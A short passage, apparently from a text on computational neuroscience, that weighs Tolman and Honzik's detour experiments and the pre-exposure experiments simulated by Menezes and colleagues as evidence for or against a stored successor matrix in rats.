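Older experiments with rats give mixed evidence. If Tolman and Honzik's rats really avoided both blocked alleys at once, they did something that a stored successor matrix doesn't allow without replay or some other correction. The pre-exposure experiments that Menezes and colleagues simulated fit a successor matrix better, though their evidence for one is indirect. They are also closer to the case of a moved goal, since the maze stayed the same and only the reward was new.
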